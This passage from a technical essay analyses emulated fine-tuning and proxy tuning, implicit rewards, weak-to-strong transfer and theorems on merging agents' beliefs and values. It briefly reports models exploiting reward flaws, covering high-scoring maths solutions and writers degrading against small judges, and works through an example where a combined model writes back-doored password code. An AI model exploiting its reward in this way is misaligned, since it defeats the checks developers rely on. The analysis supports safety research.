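J(R) = β·log Z − β·KL(R‖P).

Only the divergence depends on R, and it is zero exactly when R = P. The best tuned model is therefore the base model multiplied by the exponentiated reward.

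The same equation can be solved for the reward. If S is the optimum that starts from S₀, then r(x)/β = log(S(x)/S₀(x)) + log Z. Log Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not affect the optimum. The log ratio is the implicit reward, the score that tuning gave the text. Using this reward with L as the base model gives L(x)·S(x)/S₀(x). Emulated fine-tuning thus aims at the model that would result from tuning L on S's reward with the same penalty, if the training worked perfectly.

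In the running example, S₀ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and S = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so the implicit rewards are 1.25, −0.41 and −1.61 when β = 1. L = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) has an average reward of −0.96 and no penalty. Replacing L with S would raise the average reward to 0.64 but add a penalty of 1.10, for a total of −0.47. The combination, (0.52, 0.30, 0.18), has an average reward of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.65. Its total of −0.40 is the highest any distribution can reach.

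The derivation also explains the strength parameter α in L(x)·(S(x)/S₀(x))^α. Setting α to 2 doubles the reward relative to the penalty, which is the same as halving β.

For a whole text, the implicit reward is the sum of log(S/S₀) over its tokens. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) links this sum to contrastive decoding, with the tuned model as the expert and its base as the amateur.

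Mitchell and colleagues note that the algebra applies to any tuned model, because some reward function always makes S the optimum. They can therefore include models trained only on example conversations, without a reward. But because every tuned model has an implicit reward, having one is no evidence that it matches what the developers wanted.

### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret this kind of training as Bayesian updating. The base model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the likelihood, and the tuned model is the posterior. If no reward exceeds zero and β = 1, exp(r(x)) can be read as the probability that text x meets some standard, such as being inoffensive. The tuned model's distribution is then the base model's distribution conditioned on the text meeting that standard. Suppose the base model produces a courteous reply with probability 0.2 and a rude one with probability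 0.8, and their chances of being inoffensive are 0.9 and 0.1. The products are 0.18 and 0.08, so the tuned model produces the courteous reply with probability 0.18/0.26, or about 69%.

This interpretation makes it easier to apply pooling theory to conduct. S's probability of refusing may not be an opinion about any fact, but evidence can bear on whether a text meets a standard. If the answer depends only on the text, the same likelihood should apply to any prior, including L. However, people disagree about the standard. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, human annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time.

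The choice of a target distribution is separate from the method of approximating it, which could be fine-tuning or a change to how a program generates text. Emulated fine-tuning can therefore go wrong because S learned a poor reward or because the program approximates the target poorly. The program normalises the probabilities at every token, which only approximates normalising them over whole texts.

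In the earlier "I don't know" example, S learned its reward poorly. An ideal reward would rank the right date above "I don't know" and a wrong date below it. S could not tell the dates apart, so its reward penalised every date. When L receives this reward, the error is the ratio between S's learned change and the change tuning would have made in L.

### The experimental design

Mitchell and colleagues used three model families.

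| Family | Base models | Tuned models | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 7B and 65B | Vicuna, 7B and 33B | Conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT |
| Llama-2 | 7B and 70B | Llama-2-chat, 7B and 70B | Examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| Falcon | 7B and 180B | Falcon instruct/chat, 7B and 180B | Dialogues between people and chatbots |

In each family, they compared the small and large tuned models with two combinations. *Up-scaling* applies the small model's learned change to the large base model, as in proxy tuning. *Down-scaling* applies the large model's learned change to the small base model. Down-scaling has little practical use, because anyone who can do it already has the large tuned model, but it shows what tuning at a larger scale adds.

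The prompts came from two datasets, with 256 from each. Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dialogues contain everyday requests, such as asking for film recommendations. ELI5, from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, has harder questions about science, history and politics. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each response and scored its helpfulness by estimating the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied.

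Both measures are scaled so that the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1. A combination's score is therefore the share of the advantage of larger size that it keeps, as in the last column of the earlier Llama 2 table. This interpretation is less exact for Llama-1, where the largest tuned model has only about half as many parameters as the large base model.

### Up-scaling and down-scaling

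Up-scaling kept nearly 70% of the gain in factuality, averaged over the three families and both datasets. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model has learned to answer with a place but not which place, while the large base model has learned the facts but may answer with the year of birth. Dividing S by S₀ leaves a preference for places over years, and applying it to the large model's probabilities produces the right city.

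Up-scaling also improved helpfulness fairly consistently, but it tended to improve factuality more. The up-scaled model therefore lacked much of the large tuned model's advantage in helpfulness. If the missing part comes from what a large model learns during tuning, a larger L cannot supply it.

By contrast, down-scaling improved helpfulness more than factuality. A small base model can evidently use some of what a large model learned from tuning.

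The two stages separate cleanly only if tuning leaves the odds between competing factual answers unchanged. If tuning also makes a 70B model more likely to choose the right city over a wrong one, the ratio of its tuned and base versions contains some knowledge as well as behaviour. Some of the benefit of down-scaling could come from that knowledge.

Up-scaling changes most of the small tuned model's token probabilities only slightly and a few of them a great deal. In an answer about a cup of cauliflower, for example, the large changes included the number of calories. Because most changes are slight, text can be generated faster by having the small tuned model draft several tokens and the other two models check the whole draft at once. Drafting eight tokens at a time raised the speed on ELI5 from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens a second without changing the output, compared with 9.3 tokens a second for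 the tuned 70B model alone.

Mitchell and colleagues also tested whether up-scaling needs a safeguard like contrastive decoding's cutoff, since L(x)/S₀(x) can become very large for improbable tokens. They kept S's own weighting for tokens outside the smallest set holding 95% of S's probability. This lowered the average number of errors per Llama-2 response from 0.300 to 0.289, but limits of 90% and 80% raised it to about 0.35. Helpfulness barely changed. As expected, the safeguard seems to matter much less here than in contrastive decoding.

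### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

Another experiment used two small tuned models. Mitchell and colleagues trained one 7B Llama-2 model to be helpful and another to be harmless, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits the implicit reward to pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They then took a weighted average of the two implicit rewards:

P(x) ∝ L(x) · (S_help(x)/S₀(x))^λ · (S_safe(x)/S₀(x))^(1−λ) = L(x) · S_help(x)^λ · S_safe(x)^(1−λ) / S₀(x).

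A geometric pool of the two tuned models thus replaces S. The weights are 1, λ, 1 − λ and −1, which sum to one, so the rule preserves unanimity and is externally Bayesian.

Changing λ traded helpfulness against harmlessness smoothly, with no further training. Replacing the 7B base model with the 70B one let the combination be more helpful for a given share of harmful responses. This is encouraging evidence for pairing an aligned small model with a capable large one, because the experiment measured harm directly. However, it compared the combination only with the 7B mixture, so it doesn't show how close the combination came to a 70B model tuned directly for both aims.

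As with any geometric pool, no fixed weight suits every prompt. λ should be low for a request for help stealing a neighbour's guitars and high for a question about repairing a guitar.

### What the scores measure

Factuality is an imperfect measure of capability. A short or vague answer gives GPT-4 fewer claims to fault, so a model can improve its score by giving less information. Helpfulness is an even less direct measure of values. A critical user wants correct answers as well as a cooperative manner, and someone planning a theft might be most satisfied by a harmful answer. The results show that a larger base model mainly reduced factual errors, while tuning a larger model mainly made its responses more satisfying. This is a narrower finding than the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining and values come from tuning.

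GPT-4 supplied both scores, so a stylistic bias in its judgements could raise both. To check its factuality judgements, Mitchell and colleagues had crowdworkers label whether each of 100 ELI5 answers from a 40B Falcon model contained an error. The workers agreed with GPT-4 on 61%. GPT-4 found errors in about half the answers, so this is not far above the 50% agreement expected from unrelated labels. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77%, with a standard error of 7.8 points.

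If GPT-4 and the workers were both right whenever they agreed, these figures would mean that GPT-4 was right on about 91% of the answers and the workers on about 70%. Shared mistakes would lower both numbers. GPT-4 was probably the better judge of facts, but this check did not cover helpfulness or harmlessness.

### Small models' rewards on larger models' answers

Emulated fine-tuning requires S's implicit reward to be accurate on the text the combination generates, which may differ from anything in S's tuning data. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly warns that a reward model's accuracy on existing test responses can be misleading when the model being trained produces very different ones.

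*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) includes a direct test across sizes. An 8B Llama model learned an implicit reward from its own right and wrong solutions to maths problems. The researchers used this reward to choose the best of several solutions from an 8B or a 70B model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH-500. DPO used pairs of solutions, and the other two training methods used single solutions marked right or wrong.

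| Model writing the solutions | Training of the 8B reward | One solution | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | DPO | 44.6 | 54.0 | 55.4 | 57.0 |
| 8B | Cross-entropy | 44.6 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| 8B | KTO | 44.6 | 49.6 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 70B | DPO | 63.2 | 71.8 | 71.2 | 72.2 |
| 70B | Cross-entropy | 63.2 | 70.6 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| 70B | KTO | 63.2 | 72.6 | 67.0 | 67.2 |

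The small model's reward was useful for the larger model. With DPO, choosing among 64 solutions removed about 24% of the 70B model's errors, against 22% of the 8B model's. But nearly all the benefit for the 70B model came from the first four solutions, and with the other two methods a wider choice made the results worse. This suggests that a wider choice included more wrong solutions with misleadingly high rewards. The test covered only maths, where answers are easy to check, so it is weak evidence of how well a small model's reward would rank a larger model's responses to dangerous requests.

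*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) reports a similar problem with a separate reward model trained on a weaker model's solutions. This reward model still helped a stronger model, but the gains were smaller, and some high-scoring solutions exploited flaws in the reward. The proposed explanation is that the reward model gives a low score to any step from which the weaker model would usually fail. An implicit reward has the same tendency, since *Free Process Rewards* proves that the log ratio for a partial answer reflects the rewards of the reference model's possible continuations. When S₀ is the reference model, S/S₀ may penalize a difficult method that L could complete but S₀ could not.

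Differences in wording can also make an implicit reward rank responses wrongly. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of a response. They trained both kinds on the same preferences, starting from the same six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each kind ranked the better of two responses higher.

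| Responses tested | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New responses like those in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

In a simpler experiment, the models learned to prefer a few fixed ways of agreeing with a statement to a few ways of disagreeing. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Razin and colleagues attribute this to training, because raising the probability of one response can lower that of another with the same meaning but different tokens. If L expresses a good answer in words that S's tuning did not favour, S/S₀ may therefore count against it. In emulated fine-tuning, S also influences the wording, so the problem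 is probably less severe than when S ranks answers that L wrote alone.

In another experiment, however, they trained a 1B model to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time on new examples, although the model never generated a valid route itself. A small model can therefore learn to judge answers that it cannot write, at least on a narrow task with suitable training data.

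Broader comparisons usually favour explicit rewards. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) also found lower accuracy for DPO's implicit rewards than for standard reward models built on the same network. On *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how well rewards adapt to diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8B Llama model ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, against 70.0% for the best 8B explicit model listed. On the safety questions, where guessing would give 50%, the figures were 55.0% and 73.2%. The two models were trained differently, so the type of reward alone cannot explain the gap.

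Explicit judges can also help train models larger than themselves. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories, using small models as judges to choose between pairs of stories. They rated the writers on the Elo scale, where a higher number means more wins in paired comparisons. With a 4B judge that gave only a verdict, an 8B writer reached 1645 and a 4B writer reached 1467. With a 4B judge that reasoned first, the 8B writer's quality peaked near training step 130 and then fell, while the 4B writer's peaked near step 320. Larger models may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the paper did not establish the cause. The ratings came from a 32B model that had also labelled the judges' training data, so they partly measure agreement with that model.

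Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, transferred implicit rewards between image generators using a formula equivalent to proxy tuning. On GenEval, which checks details such as the number and position of objects, a pair of small models with 2.5 billion parameters raised an 8B model's score from 0.68 to 0.90. The small tuned model alone scored 0.93, so the larger model added nothing on this test. On a measure of human preference, the combination scored 0.336 and the small tuned model 0.332.

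Five of the six measures rose and then fell as Xie and colleagues increased the strength of the reward, and those for preference and composition peaked at strengths between about 2 and 4. Xie and colleagues note that the transfer is valid only for outputs that all the models could plausibly produce. Language models give every text some probability, but S and S₀ may have had little training on the kinds of text that only L is likely to produce, and L's best answers could be among them.

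## A four-answer example: when good values transfer and when they do not

Proxy tuning and emulated fine-tuning both multiply a large model's probabilities by S(x)/S₀(x), and both rely on this ratio to transfer the wanted behaviour and little else. An example with four possible answers shows when it does. A user asks for a program that stores passwords. The harmless answers are a working program (competent) and a broken one (incompetent). The harmful answers are a working program with a hidden back door (competent) and a broken program that openly sends the passwords to a stranger (incompetent). The example treats each answer as a single outcome and ignores how a model generates it token by token.

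| | Competent, harmless | Competent, harmful | Incompetent, harmless | Incompetent, harmful | All competent | All harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, large base model | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| S₀, small base model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| S, small tuned model | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| L·S/S₀ | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
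| Geometric pool of S and L, equal weights | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Tuning cut the small model's harmful answers from 50% to 10% and left its competence at 10%. It multiplied the probability of each harmless answer by 1.8 and of each harmful answer by 0.2. Applying these factors to L gives 0.54, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.02. Dividing these by their total, 0.84, gives the fourth row.

The combination gives a harmful answer 14% of the time, compared with 60% for L, and writes a working program 76% of the time, compared with 80% for L. L's harmful programs work five times out of six, and its harmless ones work three times out of four. The combination writes each kind as reliably as L does, and its overall rate is slightly lower only because more of its programs are harmless. Tuning multiplied the small model's odds of a harmless answer by nine, from 1:1 to 9:1. L started with lower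 odds, so the same factor raises them from 2:3 to only 6:1, which leaves the combination harmful more often than S (10%).

The geometric pool does worse on both counts, with 38% of its programs working and 27% harmful, because it uses S's own probabilities, which strongly favor broken programs. Raising S's weight to about 0.82 would lower the harmful share to 14%, but only 17% of the programs would work.

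### Harms the small model cannot recognise

The transfer succeeded because tuning penalised both harmful answers equally. But a back door is hard to spot, and a model that rarely writes a working program may be unable to tell whether a program has one. Suppose tuning leaves the probabilities of both competent answers unchanged, so that S = (0.05, 0.05, 0.81, 0.09). The factors are now 1, 1, 1.8 and 0.2. Multiplying L by them gives (0.30, 0.50, 0.18, 0.02), which already sums to one, so the program with the back door keeps its probability of 0.5.

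Tests of S alone would hardly reveal the problem. S seldom writes a working program, harmful or harmless, so its harmful share is only slightly higher, at 14% instead of 10%. The combination's harmful share is 52%, and most of the harm it removes is the crude kind that a user would notice anyway.

Increasing the strength α doesn't help much, since 1 raised to any power is still 1. With α = 2, the harmful share falls to 45%, but only because broken harmless programs become more common. Five out of eight working programs still have a back door.

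With this S, the equal-weight geometric pool gives the back-door program a probability of only 0.24, because S assigns a low probability to every working program and the pool retains some of that. Dividing by S₀ removes both S's incompetence and this accidental protection from the combination. The protection is weak, though, since the pool still produces more compromised working programs than clean ones (0.24 against 0.19).

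A larger gap in skill makes L more worth adding, but it also leaves more harms that S may be unable to judge. S could still learn to judge them, since a 1B model in the route-finding experiment by Razin and colleagues learned to recognise valid answers that it never wrote. A developer would need to find out whether S's tuning taught it to recognise the particular harms that L can produce.

### Ratios between tiny probabilities

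When S and S₀ both give an answer very low probability, the ratio of those probabilities can be large by accident. Suppose S₀ gives each working program a probability of one in a million, and tuning happens to raise the back-door program to ten in a million while leaving the clean one unchanged. Their factors are then 10 and 1. The broken programs share the rest as in the table, so their factors are still about 1.8 and 0.2. Multiplying L's probabilities by these factors gives 0.3 for the clean program, 5.0 for the back-door program, and 0.18 and 0.02 for the broken ones. After rescaling, the combination writes the back-door program 91% of the time, although S writes it only once in 100,000 answers.

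Training and testing are both unlikely to catch this. The answer adds only 0.00001 × log 10, or about 0.00002, to the divergence KL(S‖S₀), so a penalty on that divergence barely discourages the change. A trainer who scores samples from S would almost never see the answer. Yet the ratio has its full effect in the combination, because L assigns the answer a high probability.

Adding a small constant, such as 0.001, to both probabilities before dividing would lower the factor for the back-door program from 10 to about 1.01. This removes the accidental boost, but a factor so close to 1 leaves L's own probability of 0.5 almost unchanged, as when S could not recognise the harm. The safeguard that Mitchell and colleagues tested falls back on S's own weighting for improbable tokens. Applied to the whole answers in this example, it would instead suppress both working programs, so the user would get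 almost nothing but broken ones. Neither remedy supplies the missing information about which working program is safe.

### The size of the error

The effect of a faulty reward can be calculated exactly. Let r(y) be the right reward for answer y, in units where the penalty β equals 1, and let r(y) + e(y) be S's implicit reward, so that e(y) is the error. The ideal distribution is Q(y) ∝ L(y)·exp(r(y)). The actual result is P(y) ∝ L(y)·exp(r(y) + e(y)), or

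P(y) = Q(y)·exp(e(y)) / E[exp(e)],

where E is the average under Q. Taking the logarithm of Q(y)/P(y) and averaging it under Q gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal distribution to the result:

KL(Q‖P) = log E[exp(e)] − E[e].

If e is the same number c for every answer, both terms equal c and the divergence is zero. A reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer therefore does no harm. By Jensen's inequality, the divergence is positive whenever e varies among answers that Q can produce. For small errors, it is roughly half the variance of e. Hoeffding's lemma limits it to at most R²/8, where R is the difference between the largest and smallest errors.

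In the unrecognised back door example, the correct factors were 1.8 for the clean working program and 0.2 for the compromised one, but S supplied 1 for both. The errors are therefore log(1/1.8) = −0.59 for the clean program, log(1/0.2) = 1.61 for the compromised one, and zero for the two broken programs. Under Q, the average of exp(e) is 1.19 and the average of e is −0.19, so the divergence is log(1.19) + 0.19 = 0.36. Half the variance is 0.25, and the upper limit is 0.60.

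The exponential gives great weight to rare overestimates. Suppose Q gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.001, and S's reward overrates that answer by log 1000, or about 6.9, but is exactly right about every other answer. The average error is only 0.007, but the harmful answer now has a probability of 0.5, and the divergence is 0.69. If S underrated the same answer by the same amount, the divergence would be about 0.006. S's reward could therefore score very well on a test of typical good answers and still greatly overrate a rare harmful one.

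### Merging agents with different beliefs and values

In the back-door case, S may have exactly the values its developers wanted, including one against stealing passwords, but fail to detect that this program steals them. L may detect the theft but lack that value. Economists have long studied whether agents who differ in both beliefs and values can be merged into one. Their agents assign probabilities to states of the world and utilities to consequences, and rank acts by expected utility. A natural condition for merging them is the Pareto principle, under which the group should prefer one act to another if every member does.

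If the members share the same beliefs, a merger is possible. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, recalls a 1955 theorem by Harsanyi, by which the Pareto principle then makes the group's utility a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Different beliefs change the picture. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, assume that

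- the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs
- the group's values depend only on the members' values
- the group adopts any beliefs that all members share
- the whole procedure guarantees Pareto optimality, so the group never chooses an act when every member prefers another.

They prove that the group must then take its beliefs from a single member.

*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) studies one fixed set of agents instead of a rule for all possible groups, and does not assume separate pooling. The members and the group all obey Savage's axioms for expected utility, with probabilities that can be divided without limit. The paper also assumes some technical conditions, mainly that the members' beliefs or utilities are independent, meaning roughly that none is a weighted combination of the others. If the group must respect unanimous strict preferences, only dictatorial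 rules are possible. No rule is possible if the group must also side with any member who has a strict preference when the others are indifferent.

The algebra behind the conflict is simple with two agents. Mongin's 1993 working paper of the same title shows that the Pareto conditions force both the group's probabilities and its utility to be weighted sums of the members'. Write p for beliefs and u for utility, and multiply the two sums:

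(w·p_S + (1−w)·p_L)·(a·u_S + b·u_L) = wa·p_S·u_S + (1−w)b·p_L·u_L + wb·p_S·u_L + (1−w)a·p_L·u_S.

Summing each product over the states gives an expected utility. The first two terms on the right are the members' own expected utilities. The other two are the expected utilities of one agent's values under the other's beliefs. The Pareto principle rules these out because they can change while each member's own expected utility stays the same. Outside the special cases that the independence conditions exclude, they vanish only if one agent supplies both the beliefs and the values. The agent that a developer wants from S and L has S's values and L's beliefs, so its expected utility is the last term alone.

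### Spurious unanimity

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, a paper written in 1997, blames the Pareto principle. In his example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group wants it because they expect it to end the old way of life, and the other because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave the old way of life intact. Their agreement is spurious because their reasons are incompatible. Mongin argues that an observer needs reasons to endorse a project and can draw them only from the members' own reasons, which conflict here. The observer may still favour the bridge, but only by taking one group's side.

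Dietrich gives a numerical example, adapted from a story by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler. Two gentlemen consider a duel, and each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning. The first values winning at 1 and losing at −5, so his expected utility is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10. The second values winning at 1 and losing at 0, so his expected utility is 0.85. Both prefer the duel to staying at home, which is worth 0. Averaging their beliefs gives each man an even chance, and averaging their utilities gives 0.5 if the first wins and −2 if the second does. The duel's expected utility for the group is therefore −0.75, so the group refuses it even though both men prefer it.

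Weaker versions of the Pareto principle make such mergers possible. Dietrich explains that Gilboa and colleagues apply the principle only to acts whose results depend on events with agreed probabilities. This restriction leads to weighted averages of beliefs and utilities. Dietrich objects that agreed probabilities can themselves rest on conflicting beliefs, and applies the principle only when members agree on every probability. He also requires the group to update by Bayes' rule when everyone learns the same thing. Together with continuity, these conditions leave only rules that pool beliefs geometrically and utilities linearly.

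The urn in Mongin's paper shows why agreement about a probability can mislead. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then says that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Anyone who drew a black ball would have said "even", so an observer can infer that both drew white and that the total is certainly even. Linear and geometric pools would keep the 10% that each person gives to "even". Dividing out the prior, as proxy tuning does, gives only about 0.3%, because the two draws are not independent once we know whether the total is even. Merging the four possible pairs of draws into "odd" and "even" before pooling loses the information needed to get this right. If both people report probabilities for all four pairs instead, the same formula correctly puts all the probability on two white balls.

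Shared beliefs don't remove every difficulty either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers agents who each hold a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Even if they all hold the same set, one version of the Pareto principle is incompatible with respecting everyone's tastes.

### Models whose probabilities mix beliefs and values

These theorems are about rankings of acts, while a language model gives a distribution over texts. They apply only if you treat the models as agents with beliefs and utilities, want the combination to be such an agent too, and require it to respect unanimous preferences. They do not rule out any of the formulas for S and L. A signed log-linear combination of softmax probabilities always gives a valid distribution.

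Savage's framework assumes infinitely divisible probabilities, while language models choose from finite vocabularies. Mongin obtains parallel results with finitely many states in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, so this difference alone is not a reason to dismiss the theorems.

A more serious obstacle is the assumption that the utility of a consequence is the same in every state of the world. Mongin shows that the impossibility disappears if utility can vary with the state without restriction, but then an agent's preferences no longer determine its beliefs. Only the product of probability and utility affects its choices, so a probability of 0.5 with a utility of 2 has the same effect as a probability of 0.25 with a utility of 4. Dietrich notes two opposite reactions. One is to distrust unanimity even more, because any agreement might hide conflicting beliefs. The other is to give up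 the notion of belief, and with it the notion of spurious unanimity, and return to the full Pareto principle.

Language models raise the same difficulty. If S recommends a program with probability 0.9, it may assign a high probability to the program being clean, or it may give little weight to avoiding back doors. Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem assumes that someone has already separated these two explanations. Comparing S with S₀ shows what tuning changed, but tuning may have changed both the model's estimates of the facts and the weight it gives to outcomes.

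Mongin discusses a method by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind for separating them, which uses the preferences an agent would have if it held some given set of probabilities. Mongin doubts that agents can always make sense of being asked what they would prefer under those probabilities. With this method the impossibility returns, though only for part of the set of states and under stronger assumptions. For a language model, a rough equivalent is to state the facts in the prompt. If S recommends the program but declines once the prompt says that it contains a back door, the original recommendation probably came from ignorance. The test is imperfect because S may have learned to react to the words "back door" whatever the program does.

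### Copying one agent's values and another's beliefs

A developer can reply that, unlike citizens, S and L have no claim to equal influence. If L has better knowledge and S has better values, the combination should use L's beliefs and S's values. The result is coherent because it has one set of beliefs and one utility function. Dietrich's theorem permits this combination because it allows separate weights for beliefs and values. Giving L all the weight for beliefs and S all the weight for values satisfies all his conditions.

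However, such an agent ignores L's values and S's beliefs, so it is not a compromise, and it can reject an act that both members prefer. With the first gentleman's values and the second's beliefs, the duel has an expected utility of 0.15 − 0.85 × 5 = −4.1. Refusing it is sensible if the second man is right about the odds. Copying L's beliefs also causes a problem when S learns something that L has not. Dietrich shows that a group responds properly to information that reaches just one member only if every member's beliefs have positive weight.

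The formula L·S/S₀ does not carry out this copying in full. Suppose S's reward for an answer y is its expected utility. S works this out with its own beliefs, as Σ p_S(s)·u_S(y,s), summed over the possible states s. Copying would require Σ p_L(s)·u_S(y,s). If L's beliefs are correct, the difference is the error in the transferred reward:

e(y) = Σ (p_S(s) − p_L(s))·u_S(y,s).

The error is zero if S and L agree about the facts, or if the value of an answer doesn't depend on the facts they disagree about. Courtesy should therefore transfer more reliably than judgements about whether a program is safe.

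Now suppose a user asks whether to install a program with a hidden back door. Under S's values, recommending the program is better than advising against it by log 9 if the program is clean and worse by log 9 if it isn't. S assigns probability 1 to the program being clean, so tuning raised the small model's odds of recommending it from 1:1 to 9:1. L's knowledge includes the back door, but L also gives 9:1 odds for recommending the program because its training text contains many such endorsements. The formula multiplies the two models' odds and recommends the program 81 times out of 82. Tuning based on S's values and L's knowledge would have divided L's odds by nine, leaving an even chance of recommending it.

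## Weights fitted to data or changed at every token

In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) raise each model's probabilities to a power, called its weight, and multiply the results. Proxy tuning does the same with weights fixed in advance, but they fit the weights to data. The weights can be any real numbers, including negative ones, and need not sum to one. They call this combination a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool. Fitting the weights requires examples with answers that someone can check. Methods without such examples set the weights from the models' own probabilities, and some reset them at every token.

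### The sharpened pool

The members of a sharpened pool can be language models or reward models. Member i gives each answer y a score sᵢ(y), which is the log of its probability if the member is a language model and the reward itself if it is a reward model. The pool is

P(y) ∝ exp(w₁·s₁(y) + w₂·s₂(y) + … ).

With one language model p and one reward r, this becomes p(y)^α · exp(β·r(y)). Setting α to 1 gives the optimum of ordinary reward training with a penalty for moving away from p. An α above 1 sharpens the language model's distribution, and a negative β favors outputs with low reward.

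A program cannot add up this formula over every possible text, so Wang and colleagues approximate it. Their method draws n answers from the first language model, scores each with every member, and selects one with probability proportional to exp(Σ wᵢ·sᵢ(y) − s₁(y)). Subtracting s₁ accounts for drawing the answers from the first model. The divergence from the exact pool shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

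Wang and colleagues fit the weights on a few prompts with checkable answers. They start every weight at 1 and adjust them step by step to raise the average correct score of the selected answers. They can also penalise large weights, because the best weights may otherwise be infinite. For example, if a member ranks the right answer first on every example prompt, increasing its weight always helps.

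Their first test used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with images. They paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text as input, with an artificial reward that marked the right option at a chosen rate and a wrong one otherwise. They fitted α and β on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. Alone, the model scored 63.4% when sampling and 66.1% when always taking its most probable answer. The pool was generally more accurate than either the model or the reward alone. Once the reward's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing on this test, the fitted β became negative and the pool's accuracy rose again. When Wang and colleagues prevented β from going negative, its fitted value was zero and accuracy returned to about the model's own level.

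A short calculation explains the change of sign. Suppose a question has three options, and the reward marks the right one with probability a and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. Marking an option then multiplies its odds against either alternative by 2a/(1 − a), which is 18 if a is 0.9, 1 if a is one third, and 0.5 if a is 0.2. If a marked option scores 1 and the others score 0, the right β is the logarithm of this factor, which is 2.9, 0 and −0.7 respectively. A reward that is reliably wrong still provides evidence, but finding out that it is wrong requires correct answers to compare it with. A real reward model's errors are also unlikely to be random, because it may favour the same plausible mistakes as the language model.

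The second test pooled four small language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. One model wrote up to 200 answers to each problem, and all four scored them. The table gives the weights that Wang and colleagues fitted on 200 problems.

| Model writing the answers (its accuracy) | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B (43.7%) | −0.04 | 2.55 | 10.2 | 33.9 |
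| Qwen2-1.5B (44.1%) | −9.44 | −2.36 | 1.94 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (63.6%) | −3.55 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (81.5%) | 4.65 | 6.81 | 6.12 | 8.82 |

Phi-3.5-mini, the most accurate model, has the largest weight in every row. Sampling from the fitted pool tended to beat choosing answers by a single model's score or by the unweighted sum. Always taking the answer with the highest weighted score worked even better. When Phi-3.5-mini wrote the answers, every method improved results only slightly.

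The weights are large because each score is an average over the answer's tokens. For a 200-token answer, a weight of 33.9 on the average is an exponent of 0.17 on the answer's full probability. Sampling the answers from Gemma already gives Gemma's full probability an exponent of one. The exponents in the first row therefore sum to about 1.2 for answers of this length, not far from the sum of one in a geometric pool.

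In both tests, the only goal was correct answers. To use the method on an aligned small model, S, and a capable large one, L, a developer would need examples that cover conduct as well as knowledge. If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, a sample of 200 will contain about two, and the fitted weights will depend almost entirely on the other 198.

### When the weights sum to more than one

If the weights sum to s, evidence that reaches every member counts s times, as shown earlier, while evidence that reaches only one member counts w times, where w is that member's weight.

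Forecasters have a good reason to let s exceed one. Suppose ten people each give an event a 60% chance, so their odds are 1.5 to 1. A geometric pool returns 60%. With weights that sum to 2, the odds become 1.5², which is 69%, and with a weight of one each they become 1.5¹⁰, which is 98%. The first answer is right if all ten people have the same evidence, and the last is right if they started from even odds and each has independent evidence. In between, let c be the log-odds that each person gets from shared evidence and d the log-odds from private evidence. The correct total is c + 10d, while the pool gives s(c + d), so

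s = (c + 10d)/(c + d).

A sum of 2 is therefore right if one ninth of each person's evidence is private.

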